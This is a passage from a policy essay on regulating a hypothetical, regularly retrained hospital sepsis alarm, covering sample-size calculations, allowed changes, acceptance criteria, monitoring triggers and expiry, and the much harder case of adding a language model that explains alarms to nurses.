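| Sensitivity in each of the five kinds of ward | Above 75% |
| Patients without sepsis who get an alarm | Below 10% |

If the true sensitivity is 85% and false alarms are at the 10% limit, each hospital's alarm would catch 340 of its 400 sepsis cases a year. It would also sound for 1,960 patients without sepsis, more than five a day. Only about one in seven patients with an alarm would have sepsis, which is normal for this kind of software. In FDA's summary of the Bayesian Health study, 11.7% of flags were correct.

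An overall average can hide large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* put the first Epic model's combined area under the curve at 0.65, with 99.7% of the variation between results due to real differences rather than chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The imaginary maker therefore makes a separate claim for cancer wards.

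Adjusting a model to each site doesn't remove the differences between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's second model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned the model on its own records. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Between 13% and 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

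Measured sensitivity also depends on how cases are counted. The 60% figure comes from counting each hospital stay once. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, sensitivity at Michigan was 25% at the same threshold. On Epic's advice, they also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would have lowered the 60% to about 42%. The imaginary maker counts each hospital stay once and treats a case without a usable score as missed.

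### How many sepsis cases the claims need

The maker wants to show that sensitivity is above 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of passing an alarm whose true sensitivity is only 80%, and wants an alarm with a true sensitivity of 85% to pass 80% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of sepsis cases:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.80)]² ≈ 370

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a wrong pass, and the 0.842 to the 80% chance of a correct one. At a 2% sepsis rate, 370 cases take 18,500 admissions. The 12 hospitals together have 20,000 admissions a month, so they can supply this evidence in about four weeks. More detailed claims take much longer:

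| What the maker wants to show is above 80% | Sepsis cases | Admissions | Time for all 12 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity | 370 | 18,500 | 4 weeks |
| Sensitivity in five patient groups of equal size | 1,850 | 92,500 | 4.6 months |
| Sensitivity at each of the 12 hospitals | 4,440 | 222,000 | 11 months |
| Sensitivity in all five groups at every hospital | 22,200 | 1,110,000 | 4.6 years |

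Only the evidence in the first row can be gathered within a quarter. By the time the maker had fresh evidence for each hospital, it would have retrained the model three more times.

The table also understates how much data the maker needs. Each test has a 20% chance of failing a good alarm, so a good alarm would pass in all five groups only 33% of the time, and in all 12 hospitals only 7% of the time. To raise the five-group figure to 80%, the maker would need about 640 cases in each group, or 161,000 admissions in total. For a small group that makes up 5% of admissions and has the usual sepsis rate, finding even 370 cases takes 370,000 admissions, or more than 18 months.

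The Bayesian Health study had too few sepsis cases to reliably meet its target. The company wanted the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 80%, but the study included only 233 hospital visits with sepsis. With that many cases, a device with a true sensitivity of 85% would have had only about a 50% chance of meeting the target. FDA's summary also reports no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity. This is weak reassurance, because a group with a tenth of the cases would have had about 23, and its measured sensitivity could easily be 16 points too high or too low.

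The 75% claim for each kind of ward is a compromise. If the true sensitivity is 85%, about 100 cases are enough to show that it is above 75%. Four of the five kinds of ward have more than that each quarter across the 12 hospitals. Cancer wards have about 60, so the maker tests each new version there for two quarters, and they get new versions half as often.

### Allowed changes and acceptance criteria

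The rules for changes follow the US system of plans approved in advance. Bayesian Health's device has no such plan, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Under its own plan, the imaginary maker may make two changes without a new submission:

- It may retrain the model each quarter on new records from the 12 hospitals, using the same inputs and the same type of model.
- It may move a hospital's threshold by up to three points from its starting value.

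The system may not add inputs, include excluded patients, predict sepsis further ahead, change how doctors identify cases, or use antibiotic orders as an input. Wong and colleagues suggest that using antibiotic orders to predict sepsis may have contributed to the first Epic model's poor results.

The threshold range is narrow because of Epic's second model. A range from 14 to 37 would have covered all four health systems, but at Michigan a threshold of 37 would have missed far more cases than a threshold of 14. Before a hospital starts using the imaginary alarm, the maker chooses a threshold by testing the software on the hospital's records from the previous year. Those records contain about 400 cases, which is enough to show once that sensitivity there is above 80%. Retraining may change what a score of 30 means, so the maker has to retest both ends of each range for every version.

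Each new version runs silently alongside the current one for three months, as in the shadow deployment that FDA suggests for generative devices. The 12 hospitals have about 1,200 sepsis cases in that time, none of which are in the new version's training data. Because doctors respond to the current version's alarms, a new version whose alarm would have sounded ten minutes later could lose credit for a case. The new version therefore gets an extra hour whenever the current version's alarm sounds first.

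The maker may release the new version only if it meets all of these criteria:

1. It meets the three performance claims, with 95% confidence.
2. Its sensitivity is no more than three points below that of any earlier version, to prevent bio-creep.
3. Its alarms still reach nurses' screens after installation and show the version number.

The second test needs relatively few cases because every version scores the same patients. If two equally good versions disagree on 8% of sepsis cases, about 550 cases are usually enough to rule out a three-point loss. The third criterion addresses two questions from FDA's guidance on change plans: how makers will check critical safety features after an update, and how users will see which version produced a result.

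The maker also has to commit to what happens after a failure. Bayesian Health's device caught 185 of the 233 cases, or 79.4% (confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). It missed its target, but the FDA cleared it based on "the totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags. That may have been sensible for one device that doctors could use alongside their own judgment, but in a plan for quarterly updates, the same flexibility would let the maker justify releasing almost any version. OpenAI overruled its uneasy testers in 2025 because its other results looked good. The imaginary maker therefore can't offset a failed criterion with good results elsewhere.

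It can't choose a more favorable study either. Medical Device Network reports a sensitivity of 82% in an earlier study of the Bayesian Health system, so two studies of closely related software gave results on either side of 80%.

### Limits during use

Some promises should hold however the model changes. As in adaptive flight control, separate software enforces them, and retraining can't alter it:

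- The alarm cannot order treatment or silence any other monitor.
- Nobody can set a threshold outside the hospital's approved range.
- If a necessary reading is missing, the screen shows "no score" instead of staying blank, so that nurses don't mistake missing data for good news.
- After an alarm, the software stays silent about the same patient for eight hours.

Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, though it couldn't make them more accurate. It also means that a nurse who wrongly dismisses an alarm won't get another for eight hours. Hospitals must therefore keep their routine sepsis checks, which are also the fallback if the alarm fails. None of these limits can guarantee that the alarm will sound for a patient with sepsis.

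### Monitoring and expiry

Rofecoxib's label changed long after the first evidence of harm, partly because nobody had agreed in advance which findings would require a change. The imaginary maker and its hospitals agree on this before release:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The share of patients with an alarm rises by half within a month | The hospital reviews the alarms within two days and pauses the software if it can't explain the rise |
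| The alarm catches fewer than 75 of a hospital's latest 100 cases | The maker runs the previous version on the same patients and restores it if it does better; otherwise the hospital pauses the alarm |
| More than 10% of patients have no score for a day | The hospital pauses the alarm until the maker finds the cause |
| A pause lasts more than 30 days, or two new versions in a row fail | The regulator reassesses the alarm |

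The first trigger is based on what happened at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. Daily alerts from Epic's first model rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The trigger leads to a review first because the researchers didn't measure whether the extra alerts were wrong, and many could have been right, since hospitals had canceled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

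Individual hospitals can't supply the proof each quarter, so the second trigger replaces it. Fewer than 1% of hospitals would reach this trigger by chance if the true sensitivity is still 85%, while about 84% would if it has fallen to 70%. But a hospital takes three months to collect 100 cases, and by then a system at 70% would have missed about 15 more patients than one at 85%. Restoring the old version helps only if retraining caused the problem, so the maker keeps a copy of every version to check whether it did.

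Someone also has to check patients who had no alarm for sepsis, or the figures will omit the missed cases. In the Bayesian Health study, software first removed the patients who clearly had no infection or organ damage, and doctors reviewed the rest, plus a sample of those removed. The imaginary hospitals do the same. FDA (2024) requires makers of sepsis software to have a plan for detecting changes in performance, finding their causes and telling users how well the device currently works.

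The authorization expires after 12 months, even if every quarterly version has passed. The idea of an expiry date comes from safety cases for AI models, which can become outdated without anyone noticing. To renew the authorization, the maker must search again for defeaters. Wong and colleagues raise one in their 2026 study. Alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and because the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, alerts can make a model look more accurate than it is.

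### Adding a language model

Suppose the maker wants to add a language model. When the alarm sounds, the model writes a short explanation, and the nurse can ask it questions such as "Could this just be dehydration?" The change plan doesn't cover this function, so the maker must file a new submission and go through the specification again.

| Entry | For the alarm | For the language model |
|---|---|---|
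| Intended use | Warn staff about sepsis | **Can fill in:** explain alarms, without recommending treatment |
| Excluded patients | Four groups | **Can fill in:** the same groups |
| Excluded subjects | None needed | **Test a sample:** whether it refuses questions about treatment |
| Inputs | A fixed list of readings | **Blank:** nurses can type anything |
| Outputs | Alarm, no alarm or "no score" | **Blank:** nobody can list the possible replies |
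| Accuracy | Sensitivity and false alarms | **Test a sample:** how often doctors find a reply wrong or dangerous |
| Accuracy by ward | Five minimums | **Test a sample:** for each ward and each kind of question |
| Allowed changes | Retraining and small threshold moves | **Can fill in** if the supplier guarantees a fixed version; otherwise **blank** |
| Acceptance criteria | Three, all measurable | **Test a sample** for errors that someone has named; **blank** for the rest |
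| Limits during use | Enforced by separate software | **Can fill in:** it can't change scores, thresholds or records |
| Monitoring | Alarm rates and missed cases | **Test a sample:** doctors review some conversations |
| Pause and rollback | Return to routine checks | **Can fill in:** switch it off and keep the alarm |
| Expiry | 12 months | **Can fill in:** 12 months, or when the supplier changes the model |

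The entries for outputs differ the most. Even a product with more detailed outputs than the alarm can have a complete list of them. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorized in 2024, puts patients who may have sepsis into one of four risk categories. In *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues give each category a likelihood ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of sepsis. The ratio for "very high" is 8.3, so a patient with a 10% chance of sepsis before the test would have about a 48% chance after that result. No one can attach a number like this to every paragraph a language model might write.

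Testing a sample of replies gives much weaker assurance. At the earlier rates, about 27,600 patients a year would have an alarm across the 12 hospitals. If doctors checked 3,000 random explanations and found no dangerous errors, the rule of three means there could still be about 28 dangerous explanations a year. To check 3,000 replies for each of ten kinds of question in each kind of ward, doctors would have to read 150,000 replies. That would take 12,500 hours at five minutes each, and they would have to start again when the supplier changed the model.

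Some errors are easier to catch. Software can compare every number in an explanation with the patient's record. It can also check whether a stated reason affected the score. If the model writes that a fast heart rate caused the alarm, the software can replace the heart rate with a normal value and recalculate the score. A score that hardly changes suggests that the explanation is wrong, although this check can mislead when several readings matter only in combination. The check can run automatically on every explanation before the nurse reads it.

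The language model could also make the alarm less useful without changing its scores. Suppose its answers about dehydration are so reassuring that nurses dismiss 5% of correct alarms. Each hospital would lose the benefit of 17 of the 340 cases the alarm catches each year, as if sensitivity had fallen from 85% to about 81%. The quarterly tests wouldn't detect this, because the alarm would still have sounded. The maker would have to compare how nurses respond with and without the explanations, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns wards.

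A less ambitious design would let the maker fill in most of the blanks. The language model could choose from 40 sentences that doctors have approved, while ordinary software inserts the patient's readings. Bayesian Health's device already does something fairly similar by showing clinicians a summary of factors that may have contributed to a flag. Doctors could review all 40 sentences in an afternoon, and the maker could test how often the model chooses the wrong one. But a nurse who wanted to know whether the patient was just dehydrated would have to ask a doctor.
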